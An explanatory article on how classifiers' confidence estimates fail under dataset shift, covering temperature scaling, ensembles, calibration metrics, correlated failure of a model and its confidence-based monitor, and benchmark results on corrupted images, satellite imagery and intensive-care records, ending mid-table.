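# When a model's uncertainty estimates fail under the shifts they should detect

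## What a model's confidence is and how it is used to watch the model

Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning that deals with how likely each of a model's answers is to be right. Most classifiers (programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes) produce such an estimate with every answer, and the people who deploy them often use it to flag likely mistakes. If the estimate is low, the system withholds the answer or sends the case to a person.

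Suppose a hospital has trained a neural network to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia or other disease, and a second hospital adopts it. The staff there cannot check every X-ray, so they record the network's answer if the network gives it a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise, a doctor reads the X-ray. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes this arrangement, in which doctors take over when a diagnosis network's confidence is low.

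The rule works only if the probability drops on the films that the network gets wrong. The second hospital has different scanners and patients. Such a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called *dataset shift*. It is likely to cause new errors, but it may not lower the network's confidence. If it does not, wrong answers enter the record without a doctor seeing the film. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a wrong answer at 95% confidence is worse than an unsure one, because nobody has reason to question it.

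### From raw outputs to a probability

The last layer of a classification network produces one raw score, or *logit*, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

If a film gets the logits 4, 2 and 1 for the three classes, softmax turns them into the probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*, here 0.84, which is just above the hospital's threshold. Softmax returns positive numbers that sum to one whatever the logits are. They are called probabilities, but the calculation doesn't check them against the true classes, so they may not match how often the network is right.

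A common alternative to the highest probability is *entropy*, −Σ p(k) log p(k), which uses the probabilities of all the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. For the film above, it is 0.52 (with natural logarithms), against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

*Temperature scaling* corrects the confidence of a trained network by dividing all its logits by one number, T. With T = 2, the same film gets 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Dividing by a positive number keeps the classes in the same order, so the answer is unchanged, but the confidence falls below 0.8 and the film now goes to a doctor. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the correct classes the highest likelihood on held-out labelled examples. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy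 of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. They found that the networks of the day were badly overconfident, while Gillis and Trappenberg note that newer networks are often better calibrated to begin with. The method still relies on Guo and colleagues' assumption that the held-out and test examples come from the same distribution. A T chosen for the first hospital stays the same however the second hospital's films differ.

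Confidence, the highest probability a network assigns to any class, leaves out some of the information in the network's representation of a picture. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) examines the layer just before the logits, where one widely used image network represents each picture by 768 numbers. Around any given picture, only one direction of change in those numbers affects confidence to first order, so the representation can drift in the other 767 directions while confidence stays almost the same. That drift might have nothing to do with errors, so Shin and Kim added a second score, the distance between a picture's representation and those of correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class, after removing the 512 directions in which representations vary most. The combined score ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 shifted test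 settings across five networks. The gain was largest for networks whose confidence ranked errors poorly and shrank to almost nothing where it already ranked them well. The representation therefore contains some information about errors that confidence discards, though how much depends on the network.

### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

A network's prediction for a film can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is noise in the data (*aleatoric* uncertainty). Two patients may have films that look the same although only one of them has pneumonia, and no number of additional training films would show which one. The second is lack of knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). The film may come from a kind of patient who was rare in the training data, in which case more films of such patients would help. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that should rise when the network is moved to a new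 hospital.

A single set of probabilities cannot separate the two, so several methods collect more than one prediction for the same input. *Monte Carlo dropout* makes use of a training technique, dropout, that switches off a random part of the network at each step. If the random switching stays on during use, repeated passes over one film give slightly different probabilities, and their spread serves as a measure of uncertainty. A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks, commonly five, that start from different random values and train separately on the same task. Users average the members' predictions and read their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. (*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of candidate answers and can sit on top of any of these methods.)

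Suppose four networks each estimate the probability that a patient has pneumonia. If all four give 0.5, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and the networks' own predictions also average 1 bit, so the difference between the two is zero. If two networks give a probability of 1 and two give 0, the averaged prediction is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so the difference is 1 bit. The networks' average entropy represents noise, and the difference represents lack of knowledge.

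Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between noise and ignorance a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as either, depending on the chosen model and measurements. For example, an ambiguous film may stop being ambiguous once the network also receives a blood test. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, a large benchmark of image classifiers, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) expected the measure of ignorance to do best on unfamiliar classes and the measure of noise to do best on ordinary test images. The second expectation broadly held, but the first did not.

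Mistakes that all the models share don't show up as disagreement. Four networks trained on the same films can all make the same mistake, with great confidence, when the scanner changes. The variants that dropout produces are especially alike because they are thinned copies of one network, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to understate uncertainty far from the training data. Separately trained networks tend to arrive at more varied solutions, which is the usual explanation for the better record of deep ensembles. However, five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one.

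### Calibration, ranking and referral

A model has good *calibration* if its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual summary of how far it falls short is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

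ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total number. Suppose the network has made 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0 = 0.075. That is only half the gap in the 0.9 group, which is the group that the hospital's rule lets through. The staff would expect 10 wrong answers among those 100 and would get 25.

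The ECE also depends on the choice of bins and becomes unreliable on small test sets. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses the *Brier score*, which needs no bins. For each case, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probability of each class and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest), and it averages these sums over all cases. Lower is better. The film with probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 scores about 0.04 if the first class is correct and 1.50 if the second is. The score depends on both calibration and how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones, so a bad score does not show which of them has failed.

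The standard measure of separation alone is the *AUROC*. For a monitor of errors, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 200 predictions above give 0.59, which is only slightly better than guessing.

The hospital's rule is an instance of *selective prediction*, in which a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and refers the other cases. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those. With the threshold at 0.8, coverage in the example is 0.5 and risk is 0.25, compared with an error rate of 0.325 with no referral. As a monitor, the rule catches 40 of the network's 65 errors, so its *miss rate*, the share of errors it fails to refer, is 25/65, or about 0.38. Raising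 the threshold generally lowers both the miss rate and coverage, until the rule refers every film, missing no errors but saving no work.

### Kinds of shift

What has changed between the two hospitals matters for all of these measures. In *covariate shift*, only the inputs change. For example, a new scanner renders the same lungs with a different contrast, but any given film still supports the same diagnosis as before.

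In *label shift*, the outcomes become more or less common while the films within each class look the same as before. Suppose we ignore the third class, and the network correctly gives a film a 0.9 probability of pneumonia at a hospital where half the patients have it. By Bayes' rule, the film multiplies the odds of pneumonia by nine, from even to 9 to 1. At a hospital where one patient in ten has pneumonia, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the same film only makes them even, and the correct probability is 0.5. The network still returns 0.9 because its output depends only on the film.

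*Concept shift* changes which outcome goes with a given input, as when doctors adopt a new definition of pneumonia. It is the hardest case for this sort of monitor because confidence, entropy and ensemble disagreement are all functions of the film. If the films stay the same and only the correct answers change, these quantities cannot change.

Moving a model from one hospital to another seldom produces only one of these kinds of shift. In the chest X-ray data that Roschewitz and colleagues use, the scanners, patient population and disease frequency all change together. Jaeger and colleagues add inputs that belong to none of the model's classes, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest network by mistake, for which any answer the network gives is wrong.

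### Three failures that can come apart

An uncertainty estimate can fail because confidence no longer matches accuracy, because errors no longer rank below correct answers in confidence, or because the estimate no longer distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. These are failures of three different properties, which people often treat as one and call "good uncertainty".

Suppose that at the second hospital the network gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, and that half its answers are wrong. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but the calibration is poor, because the average confidence is 0.97 and the accuracy is 0.5. Jaeger and colleagues argue that referral needs only the ranking, since a threshold picked on held-out data can limit errors among the accepted cases to, say, 5%, whether or not the scores are true probabilities. That is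 correct as long as the held-out data resemble the data in use. In the example, a threshold of 0.97 would catch every error, but the hospital has set its threshold at 0.8, which catches none despite the perfect ranking, and it cannot find the better value without labelled films of its own. Jaeger and colleagues also chose thresholds meant to hold the error rate among accepted CIFAR-100 images to 15%. The error rate stayed within that limit on ordinary test images but began to exceed it once the researchers corrupted the images.

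Conversely, a model that reports 0.8 for every film and is right four times in five has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, and a rule based on its confidence refers either every film or none. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about a model that always predicts the overall class frequencies. In practice, rounding can cause a milder version of this problem. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many very high confidences to exactly 1, which erases the order among them. For a transformer network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.86 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.95 in 64-bit. The rounding changes each confidence by less than a millionth, far too little to noticeably affect the ECE.

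Detecting unfamiliar inputs, known as *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, is another separate task. A detector may correctly flag every film from a new scanner even though the network reads those films well, and it may pass an ordinary film that the network gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues object that researchers commonly present such detectors as a way to catch a classifier's errors but test only whether they can tell familiar data from unfamiliar. Their benchmark scored methods by the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all thresholds, so lower scores are better. One leading detector measures how far an image's representation lies from those of the training classes. In one comparison, on images from classes absent in training, it did somewhat better than plain confidence, scoring 0.219 against 0.238. It did much worse, at 0.158 against 0.070, on new varieties of classes the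 network already knew, where a correct answer was still possible. A hospital whose new patients have the usual diseases is closer to this second case.

### When the model and its monitor fail together

Engineers met the underlying problem in software for critical systems, long before neural networks. One way to guard against programming errors is to have several teams write the same program and combine the outputs by vote, in the hope that the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that failures can be correlated even if the teams never copy from each other. Let θ(x) be the share of all programs the teams might write that fail on input x. One program fails with probability E[θ], the average over inputs. Two programs from separate teams fail on the same input with probability E[θ²], which equals E[θ]² plus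 the variance of θ. Failures are therefore independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard. If half the inputs never cause failure and the other half cause one program in five to fail, each program fails 10% of the time and two fail together 2% of the time, twice what independence predicts.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to a pair with different jobs, one that makes errors and one that should catch them, and this is the form that suits a model and its monitor. Let e be the model's error rate under some condition, such as a particular hospital, and m the monitor's miss rate there. Undetected errors then make up e × m of the cases. Over a range of conditions their average is

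E[em] = E[e]E[m] + Cov(e, m)

The covariance is positive when the monitor's miss rate tends to be high under the conditions where the model's error rate is high, a pattern called *correlated failure*.

Suppose that at the first hospital the network's error rate e is 0.1 and the monitor's miss rate m is 0.2. Of 1,000 films, the network gets 100 wrong and the monitor misses 20 of those errors. At the second hospital e is 0.3 and m is 0.6, so the network gets 300 of 1,000 films wrong and the monitor misses 180 of those errors. An analyst who correctly predicted that errors would triple, but assumed the miss rate measured at the first hospital would still hold, would expect 60 missed errors, a third of the actual number.

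If both conditions are equally common, undetected errors average 100 per 1,000 films. The average error rate is 0.2 and the average miss rate is 0.4, so the figure would be 80 if e and m were uncorrelated. The other 20 come from their covariance, 0.02. This effect is separate from the damage done by a monitor that is worse on average. If m stayed at 0.2 in both conditions, the average would be 40. Doubling the average miss rate raises it to 80, and it reaches 100 because the monitor misses a larger share of errors in the condition where errors are more common. Ghanem proposes the ratio of the actual figure to the uncorrelated one, here 100/80 or 1.25, as a measure of the dependence. A value of 1 indicates independence, and anything above it indicates correlated failure.

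If some common difficulty pushes both the error rate and the miss rate up, their covariance cannot be negative. But a difficult film need not raise the miss rate. A blurred film may well cause more errors and also lower the network's confidence, so that the monitor catches a larger share of them. The hospital's rule relies on this, and whether it happens has to be measured for each kind of shift. There is some reason for pessimism before measuring. Ghanem, who writes about AI systems that write code and others that check it, argues that errors are more likely to be missed when the two share an origin, because a family of models tends not to detect the kinds of flaws it tends to produce. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis that still needs direct testing across all the roles such systems play. A network's confidence is an extreme case of shared origin, because the answer and the alarm are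 computed from the same logits.

The remedy would be an *independent signal*, meaning evidence about the model's errors that fails independently of the model. The doctor in the hospital's rule may not provide one. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, a case study of people who search X-ray films for cancer using a computer tool, treats the correlation between human and machine failures as a central quantity to estimate. Ghanem observes that a person who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer gives an independent one, and this applies to a doctor who receives a referred film with the network's diagnosis printed on it.

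## Calibration on corrupted and newly collected images

Photographs are convenient for testing whether confidence falls as errors rise, because a researcher can damage a labelled picture by a chosen amount and still know what it shows. Ovadia and colleagues ran such a test in 2019, and much later work starts from it. They trained networks on clean pictures from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then tested the networks on copies of the test pictures with 16 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, at five strengths each. They wanted to know whether confidence would drop along with accuracy, so that a threshold chosen on clean pictures would send more of the damaged ones to a person.

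### The 2019 experiment

Ovadia and colleagues compared the confidence of a single unmodified network, their baseline, with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of ten networks, and *stochastic variational inference*, which learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights instead of one value. They also tested applying dropout or variational inference to the last layer alone, which takes less computation. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE for the four main methods over the shifted versions of each dataset. Its last column comes from a different task, predicting whether people will click on an online advertisement.

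| Method | CIFAR-10 (median, upper quartile) | ImageNet (median, upper quartile) | Ad clicks (median, upper quartile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |

On a quarter of the damaged CIFAR-10 sets, the plain network's confidence was off by about 29 percentage points or more. Temperature scaling cut the median error by three fifths but the upper quartile by only three eighths, so it helped least where the damage was worst. Dropout had the lowest median, but its upper quartile was hardly better than temperature scaling's. Ensembles were the best calibrated under heavy damage. On ImageNet, they cut the median and the upper quartile by about two thirds, while temperature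 scaling cut both by less than a third.

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so the extra capacity might have explained the result. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice the usual number of filters and found them no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. The check is only partial, since doubling is far short of a tenfold increase. The first five networks in the ensemble provided most of the benefit.

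The advertising results are a reason not to generalize too far from the image results, because they show that the best method can depend on both the data and the measure. Each example in the advertising data has 26 categorical features, and the researchers simulated a changing market by replacing features with random tokens at a set probability. Temperature scaling worsened the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113, and ensembles barely changed it. But ensembles still had the best Brier score until the replacement probability passed 60%.

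In two further tests, the new inputs belonged to none of the model's classes. A text classifier trained on ten newsgroup topics was tested on messages from ten others, and only ensembles gave consistently higher entropy on these than on messages from familiar topics. The other test mixed DNA sequences from the ten classes of bacteria used in training with sequences from 60 new classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 0.9 confidence were correct, so more than a third of the answers accepted at a referral threshold of 0.9 would have been wrong.

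Small benchmarks also gave a misleading ranking of the methods. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but by far the best Brier score when the digits were rotated or moved a long way. That advantage did not carry over to larger problems, and the method was hard to get working at all on ImageNet.

### Why one temperature cannot fit both kinds of data

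Temperature scaling can fail under shift because it applies the same temperature to every image, as a two-class example shows. Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and on every clean picture the winning logit is 3 higher than the other. Softmax turns that difference into a confidence of 0.95. If the network is right 90% of the time, a temperature of 1.37 calibrates it perfectly by lowering the confidence to 0.90. Now suppose that blurring the pictures shrinks the difference to 2 and reduces accuracy to 60%. The confidence would be 0.88 without temperature scaling and 0.81 with it, which is still 21 points too high. A system that refers pictures with confidence below 0.8 for review would refer none of the blurred ones.

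Calibrating the model on the blurred pictures takes a temperature of about 4.9. On the clean pictures, that temperature would give a confidence of 0.65 for answers that are right 90% of the time. No single temperature suits both sets, and finding the right one for the blurred pictures requires knowing the model's accuracy on them, which can't be estimated from unlabelled pictures without further assumptions.

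Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, worked out exactly when calibration survives a covariate shift. Take all the inputs to which a network assigns the same set of class probabilities s, and average over them the true probability of each class k. Calibration carries over from the old data to the new if and only if those averages agree:

E_old[P(Y = k | X) | f(X) = s] = E_new[P(Y = k | X) | f(X) = s], for every k and s

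Here f(X) is the network's output for input X. The condition is weaker than requiring the old and new inputs to look alike. In Dong and colleagues' example, the inputs are points on a line, centred on −0.5 in the old data and on 0.5 in the new, and both the network's output and the true probability depend only on the distance from zero. The points x and −x therefore have the same output and the same true probability, so the calibration error stays the same although the inputs have moved. Shift harms calibration when, at a given confidence, the network is less accurate on the new inputs than on the old ones.

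The condition also explains why no temperature can repair that damage. Dividing the logits by T maps sets of probabilities one-to-one, so inputs that shared a set before the division still share one afterwards. If the averages for such a group differ between old and new data, they differ at every temperature, and the user can calibrate for the old data or the new data but not both.

Sometimes the correction changes confidence in the wrong direction. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes a test in which temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays, CheXpert, were applied unchanged to another, MIMIC-CXR. The ECE moved slightly, in no consistent direction, but confidence on wrong answers rose in all four cases. The fitted temperatures were below 1, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. This helps when a network is underconfident on familiar films, but on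 unfamiliar ones it also raised confidence in the mistakes. Most of that rise did not show up in the ECE because the ECE is an average.

With two classes, temperature scaling also cannot change which cases a hospital refers if it always refers the least confident tenth. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC stays the same too. With more classes, the order can change somewhat. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about degraded images, likewise concludes, after temperature scaling failed in its tests, that the method redistributes probability but cannot create a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

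### Why averaging separate networks helps

When an ensemble's members disagree, its averaged confidence falls. Suppose five networks each give 0.9 to the class they predict. On a clean picture all five predict "cat", and the average is 0.9. On a noisy picture three predict "cat" and two predict "dog", so the average for "cat" is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.58. The ensemble's confidence has fallen by 32 points although no member has become less confident. Training made the members agree on clean images but did not constrain them to agree on images far from those.

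An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members differ, and large networks trained on the same data may not differ enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested a low-compute ensemble on satellite images by freezing a large pretrained network and training five separate final layers on top. Under simulated cloud, this helped only partly. For one of the networks, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third of five cloud strengths but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. All five layers received the same representation of each image, so if cloud had made a forest look like a lake in that representation, all five would have worked from the same error.

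### Changes of scanner, stain, place and population

Artificial corruption is easy to control, but findings on it do not always hold for images from a new place. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with real or realistic shifts. In three tasks, the images came from a new scanner (mammograms, chest X-rays and retinal photographs, the last two also from different patients), and in a fourth, the laboratories stained their tissue slides differently. The other four tasks used wildlife photographs from new locations, new sub-populations of everyday classes (in two tasks), and drawings and paintings of objects that the models had learned from photographs.

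Training from a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, gave substantially better calibration on shifted data than training from random weights, whatever correction followed. Part of the gain in the Brier score reflects higher accuracy, but the ECE improved too. Model size does not explain the better calibration, because when Roschewitz and colleagues compared two copies of the same architecture, one pretrained and one trained from scratch, the pretrained copy was better calibrated.

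Adding unrelated pictures to the calibration set was the most effective correction for single models. The researchers added photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images, labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class, and fitted the temperature on the mixture. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even for mammograms, which look nothing like the textures. Simple temperature scaling with the textures did at least as well as *energy-based scaling*, a more complex method that is designed for shifted data and also uses unrelated pictures. When all the methods used the textures, the differences between them were no longer significant.

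It is fairly clear that this works because the temperature has to rise to fit pictures on which any confidence is misplaced, and a higher temperature lowers confidence on everything. That helps when later data are harder, but the adjustment is the same before and after the shift, so it does not signal the change. Lowering confidence on everything also explains why Roschewitz and colleagues found that, on five of the eight tasks, better calibration on shifted data went with worse calibration on familiar data, sometimes by a wide margin. A hospital that used the textures and then met no shift would refer patients unnecessarily.

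Changing the training instead of the output had a similar effect. The researchers combined *label smoothing*, which replaces a target of 1 with a slightly lower value, and *entropy regularisation*, which penalises sharply peaked predictions. Without any later correction of the outputs, models trained from scratch with both techniques had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on the two sets of everyday classes their ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither technique was as consistent alone. After a later correction, no training method reliably beat the ordinary one. A method that adjusts the temperature used for each image by the image's distance from the training images greatly improved calibration on mammograms but worsened it on tissue slides under some corrections.

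Ensembles of three randomly chosen models were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever correction the researchers used, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated. But the textures no longer helped when the models were ensembled. They often raised the error on shifted data, notably for mammograms, retinal photographs and tissue slides, and raised it by more on familiar data.

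Roschewitz and colleagues do not explain this reversal, but a likely cause is that both remedies lower confidence. Averaging lowers it wherever the members disagree, and a temperature inflated by textures then lowers it further, to below accuracy. The researchers also found that correcting each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while correcting the finished ensemble gave better calibration on familiar data for five tasks. We would expect this pattern if members that are each well calibrated on familiar images become underconfident there once averaged. Testing this explanation would require the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, because the ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

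### What newer architectures changed

The 2019 image experiments used *convolutional* networks, which slide small filters across the picture. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet, on corrupted copies of its pictures, and on three newly collected test sets: one gathered by the original procedure, one of drawings and other renditions, and one of photographs that an older network had misclassified. Calibration still worsened as the corruption grew more severe. It worsened more slowly for vision transformers, which use an architecture first built for language, and for MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions. For these families, Minderer and colleagues judged the loss of accuracy to be the bigger practical problem.

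In their 2021 study, Minderer and colleagues credited architecture more than pretraining. For one convolutional family, raising the number of pretraining images from 1.3 million to 300 million left the ECE on clean images at about 0.0185 after temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues found that pretraining mattered a great deal, but they compared models with and without it on shifted images, so the two findings need not conflict. The findings on model size also differ with the models compared. Larger models kept their calibration better under shift in the 2021 study, where many had been pretrained on huge collections, whereas calibration tended to get worse with size among models trained from scratch on the eight tasks.

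Later evidence has weakened the case for crediting architecture. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) confirms the broad trend: on both corrupted ImageNet images and the hard photographs, older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the shift grew, while current ones moved only slightly toward overconfidence. But ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was among the steadiest models, and it remained underconfident even under severe shifts. Underconfidence is still a calibration error, though it is safer than overconfidence in a monitor because it sends too many cases to people rather than too few.

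Referral depends on more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues calculated the combined cost of mistakes and referrals for two models from the same family. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower combined cost at every referral rate up to 70%.

### Satellite images, where the improvement did not hold

Lehmann and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that modern pretraining has not solved the problem. They compared 16 image networks, eight of them pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures and most of the rest on ordinary photographs. On clean images, both groups had accuracies of about 0.84 and ECEs below 0.04. Simulated cloud of medium strength cut average accuracy to 0.34 and raised the ECE to 0.400 for the satellite group and 0.241 for the other. After temperature scaling fitted on clean images,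 these ECEs were slightly higher, at 0.403 and 0.251.

Calibration on clean images was a poor predictor of calibration under cloud. The ranking by clean ECE and the ranking under medium cloud had a correlation of 0.07, though 16 networks are too few for a precise estimate. Minderer and colleagues had reported the opposite for ImageNet models, where the best calibrated on familiar images generally remained the best on unfamiliar ones. Lehmann and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of frozen pretrained networks, and full retraining might have given a different result.

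They suggest that pretraining on satellite pictures makes the representation too stable. On a measure of how well the arrangement of the images survives corruption, where 1 means unchanged, the satellite group scored 0.82 and the group trained on photographs scored 0.61. If the representation hardly changes when cloud covers the land, the final layer receives nothing that would lower its confidence. Consistent with this, confident errors on images whose representation had changed more than most made up 14% of predictions in the satellite group and 6% in the other. The evidence is a correlation across a few networks, and one satellite network, Panopticon, was stable but the least overconfident of them all.

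The same experiments tested referral directly. On clean images, withholding the least confident tenth of predictions improved accuracy on the rest, but under heavy corruption the gain shrank to about zero. That near-zero gain exaggerates the failure, because withholding a tenth can't help much when most answers are wrong. Under the heaviest cloud, only 15% of answers were right, so even a perfect ranking could have raised accuracy to at most 17% (0.15 / 0.9).

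A fairer measure is the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all thresholds, minus the rate a perfect ranking would give. This excess was 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 under medium cloud and 0.201 under the heaviest cloud. Ranking the cases at random gives an excess of −a ln a, where a is the accuracy, or roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 for the three conditions. The networks' excess was therefore about a quarter of the random figure on clean images, half under medium cloud and seven tenths under the heaviest. Their confidence still helped identify errors under cloud, but it helped least when errors were most common, which is the pattern of correlated failure.

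### The repairs of 2026 and what they leave

Some recent methods try to improve calibration by changing how the network is trained. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed that calibration is often best early in training and then deteriorates while accuracy improves only a little. Their method saves a copy of the network from this early stage and penalises the final network if its predictions move too far from the copy's. This cut the ECE on clean CIFAR-10 from 3.36% to 0.54%. On corrupted images, the ECE was lower than with most rival methods at every corruption strength.

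Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on easy science questions, where the method cut the ECE from 6.5% to 1.7%. On questions that required everyday knowledge, the ECE fell proportionally less, from 25.4% to 12.5%, and remained above the original 6.5% on the science questions. Better calibration also did little to help recognise unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images rose from 0.874 to 0.892.

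Other methods correct the output with something more flexible than a single temperature. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) presents one that had the lowest average error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images at all five corruption strengths, lower even than a competitor that learned from extra, unrelated images. The error of every method in the comparison, including this one, rose with the strength of the corruption.

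Dong and colleagues went furthest, by using unlabelled pictures from the new source. Their training adds a penalty when familiar and new inputs with the same confidence differ in their estimated chance of being right. In their hardest test, a small network learned digits from two collections of handwriting and then read house numbers in street photographs. The ECE was 61.9% without correction, 61.3% with temperature scaling and 21.5% with the new method. When the researchers used labels for the street photographs, it was 1.03%. The difference between the last two figures is due to the lack of labels. The method estimates the chance of being right with an extra output layer on the same network. That layer learns from the same handwriting, so its estimates can go wrong on the photographs for the same reasons as the network's answers.

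Across these experiments, the best methods removed roughly half to two thirds of a plain model's calibration error under heavy shift. Ensembles cut the upper quartile of the error on ImageNet from 0.164 to 0.053, and Dong and colleagues' method cut the error on house numbers by about the same proportion. Pretrained models start from a lower error, at least on ordinary photographs. When the damage to ordinary photographs is mild, the remaining error is small enough that a confidence threshold might be usable with a margin. When the damage is severe, the error is too large for that, and a user without labels cannot tell from the confidence alone whether the damage is mild or severe.

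Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for the missing signal in the network's internal representation, for example by measuring how far a new image lies from the training images. Shin and Kim's distance score partly supports this idea, but it could fail for the satellite networks. If cloud hardly changes their internal representation, a distance computed from it may also stay small, and the user would need a check on the images that does not use the same network.

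## Intensive-care records from unfamiliar patients and hospitals

Hospital records make this kind of check easier to build because each patient is a row of measurements. One can fit a statistical model directly to the rows, without using the predicting network, and score how unusual a new patient is. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) compared two simple models of this kind with the uncertainty estimates of networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital, to test which scores would flag patients unlike those in the training data.

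### Three tests on two databases

The records came from two American databases. MIMIC-III covers one hospital in Boston, and eICU covers many hospitals across the country. Ulmer and colleagues kept adult stays of at least 48 hours, which left 21,139 in MIMIC-III and 38,072 in eICU. About one stay in eight ended in death. They took 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, from the first 48 hours of each stay and computed six statistics for each measurement over seven stretches of time, giving 588 features.

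Their networks included a plain network, one with temperature scaling, one with Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble. They also tried an *anchored* ensemble, which pulls each member towards a different random set of weights, and Bayes-by-Backprop, a form of variational inference. The two models of the records themselves were an *autoencoder*, which compresses a record and tries to reconstruct it, and *probabilistic principal component analysis*, which uses the main directions in which patients vary to estimate how probable a record is. A large reconstruction error or a low probability marks a patient as unusual.

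AUROC has two uses in this work. The mortality AUROC compares the predicted risks of patients who die with those of patients who survive. Most of the networks had a mortality AUROC of about 0.85 in both databases. The detection AUROC compares the uncertainty scores of unfamiliar patients with those of familiar patients.

The first test imitated faulty data. Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record, and repeated this for 100 features. For most of the networks, detection got harder as the factor grew, when it should have got easier. Their AUROC fell well below 0.5, meaning they were more confident about corrupted records than about genuine ones. This did not happen with the autoencoder, the component analysis, the anchored ensemble or Bayes-by-Backprop.

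For the second test, they withheld a group of patients from training and then ran the trained models on it. The table shows some of the groups from MIMIC-III. For each group, it gives the share of features whose averages differed significantly from those of the remaining patients, and a standard network's approximate AUROC for predicting mortality in that group.

| Withheld group | Features that differ | Mortality AUROC | Did the networks' uncertainty flag the group? |
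|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 70% | 0.35 | Yes |
| Elective admissions | 64% | 0.88 | No |
| Emergency admissions | 59% | 0.74 | No |
| Acute or unspecified kidney failure | 57% | 0.78 | No |
| Thyroid disorders | 39% | 0.81 | No |

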